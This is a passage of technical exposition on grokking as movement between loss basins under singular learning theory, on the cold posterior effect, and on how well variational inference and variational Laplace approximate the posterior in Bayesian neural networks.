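### Grokking as movement between basins

When two basins fit the training data equally well, the posterior favours the one with more prior probability close to its minimum. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models whose parameters the data cannot fully determine, measures this with the local learning coefficient, λ. The prior probability of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a low λ means many nearby settings fit almost equally well. If the data determine all D parameters, λ is D/2. In the earlier model where the data determine only the sum of two weights, λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

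With n training examples, the log posterior probability of a basin is approximately

−nL − λ log n

plus a constant that is the same for all basins, where L is the basin's lowest average loss. If two basins fit equally well but their coefficients differ by 10, then with 1,000 examples the basin with the lower λ has about 10³⁰ times as much posterior probability.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that a network that memorises its training data is in a basin with a high λ, and that grokking is a move to a basin with a lower one. If so, late training can bring the implicit distribution closer to the posterior by moving more runs into the basin that holds most of the posterior probability, though the runs within each basin may still be too close together to match the posterior.

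One test of the idea used two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate used only training data, so it may signal an improvement that the training loss does not show.

The case for a falling λ rests mainly on the measurements, because the formulas from Cullen and colleagues give weaker support. For this network, the formula for a memorising solution puts λ between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the one for a generalising solution gives 80,896, but if λ falls, the generalising value should be lower. The two values are not directly comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also describe the second as a reference value that a trained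 network can fall below, for instance when many of its hidden units duplicate one another.

The theory also doesn't explain how a training run moves from one basin to another. It describes how posterior probability shifts as the dataset grows, while grokking happens as training continues on a fixed dataset. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not analyse stochastic gradient descent directly. Gradient noise could carry a run across, and Power and colleagues found that noise and weight decay helped. But gradient noise can't be the whole explanation, because some networks generalised without weight decay even when every step used the full dataset, provided the training set contained a large enough share of the questions.

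After the networks had generalised, λ continued to fall but the trace of the Hessian began to rise. Maclaurin and colleagues' entropy estimate depends on that trace, so it would show entropy falling faster while the networks were moving towards solutions that are simpler by the standards of singular learning theory.

### Whether a closer approximation predicts better

In the Gaussian example, the stopping time with the smallest KL divergence did not give the best predictions. For deep networks, even the exact posterior may not give the best predictions. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that image and text classifiers predicted better when their weights were sampled from a sharpened posterior, with a temperature below 1, than from the ordinary one. This cold posterior effect matters for early stopping because training beyond the KL optimum also produces a distribution narrower than the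 posterior.

One proposed explanation is a poor prior. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the usual Gaussian prior on the weights favours unsuitable functions, in which case giving it less influence should help. Aitchison proposed another, based on how people build datasets. If a benchmark includes only images on which several labellers agree, each label carries more information than one labeller's opinion. When S labellers independently choose the same label, the likelihood is the probability that one labeller would choose it, raised to the power S. An ordinary likelihood counts only one of those S choices, so the posterior is too wide.

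*Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks* (Unlu and Aitchison, 2021) uses a related adjustment called tempering, which multiplies the KL divergence from the prior in the variational lower bound by β. The distribution that maximizes this bound is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power 1/β, so β = 0.1 counts every example ten times. In the Gaussian example, this changes the posterior from N(0.9, 0.1) to N(0.989, 0.011). A temperature of 0.1 also sharpens the prior and gives N(0.9, 0.01).

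Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence of the cold posterior effect in their HMC experiments, which casts doubt on how general it is. They attributed most of the effect to data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). With augmentation, the likelihood is not well defined, because it is unclear how many observations an image and its altered copies should count as. Cold posteriors can improve predictions in common training setups, but that may reflect a badly specified likelihood or prior more than a failure of Bayesian averaging.

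Unlu and Aitchison found a more direct conflict between approximating the posterior and predicting well. They used standard variational inference to train 18-layer image classifiers, giving each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with a trainable mean and standard deviation. The standard deviations started at about 5% of the prior's, so their logarithms had to increase by 3 to reach the prior's value. With the usual learning rate, each logarithm could move by at most about 4 in 100 epochs. Training could therefore end while the distributions were still far too narrow.

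Raising the learning rate for only the standard deviations let them grow, which raised the variational lower bound, but test accuracy and test log-likelihood both fell. The networks that predicted best had weight distributions so narrow that they were almost MAP estimates with a little noise added. Early stopping improved prediction here by keeping the approximation poor. The distributions also started narrow and widened during training, the opposite of what happens in ordinary training.

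The conflict partly depends on the method. Unlu and Aitchison's alternative, variational Laplace, uses the same family of distributions but replaces random draws of the weights with a penalty based on squared gradients. Raising the learning rate for the standard deviations changed its test results much less. On CIFAR-10 it classified 92.4% of test images correctly, compared with 90.8% for the MAP estimate and 91.1% for standard variational inference using the mean weights. These are the best results over several values of β, so they don't show that the untempered posterior would have predicted best.
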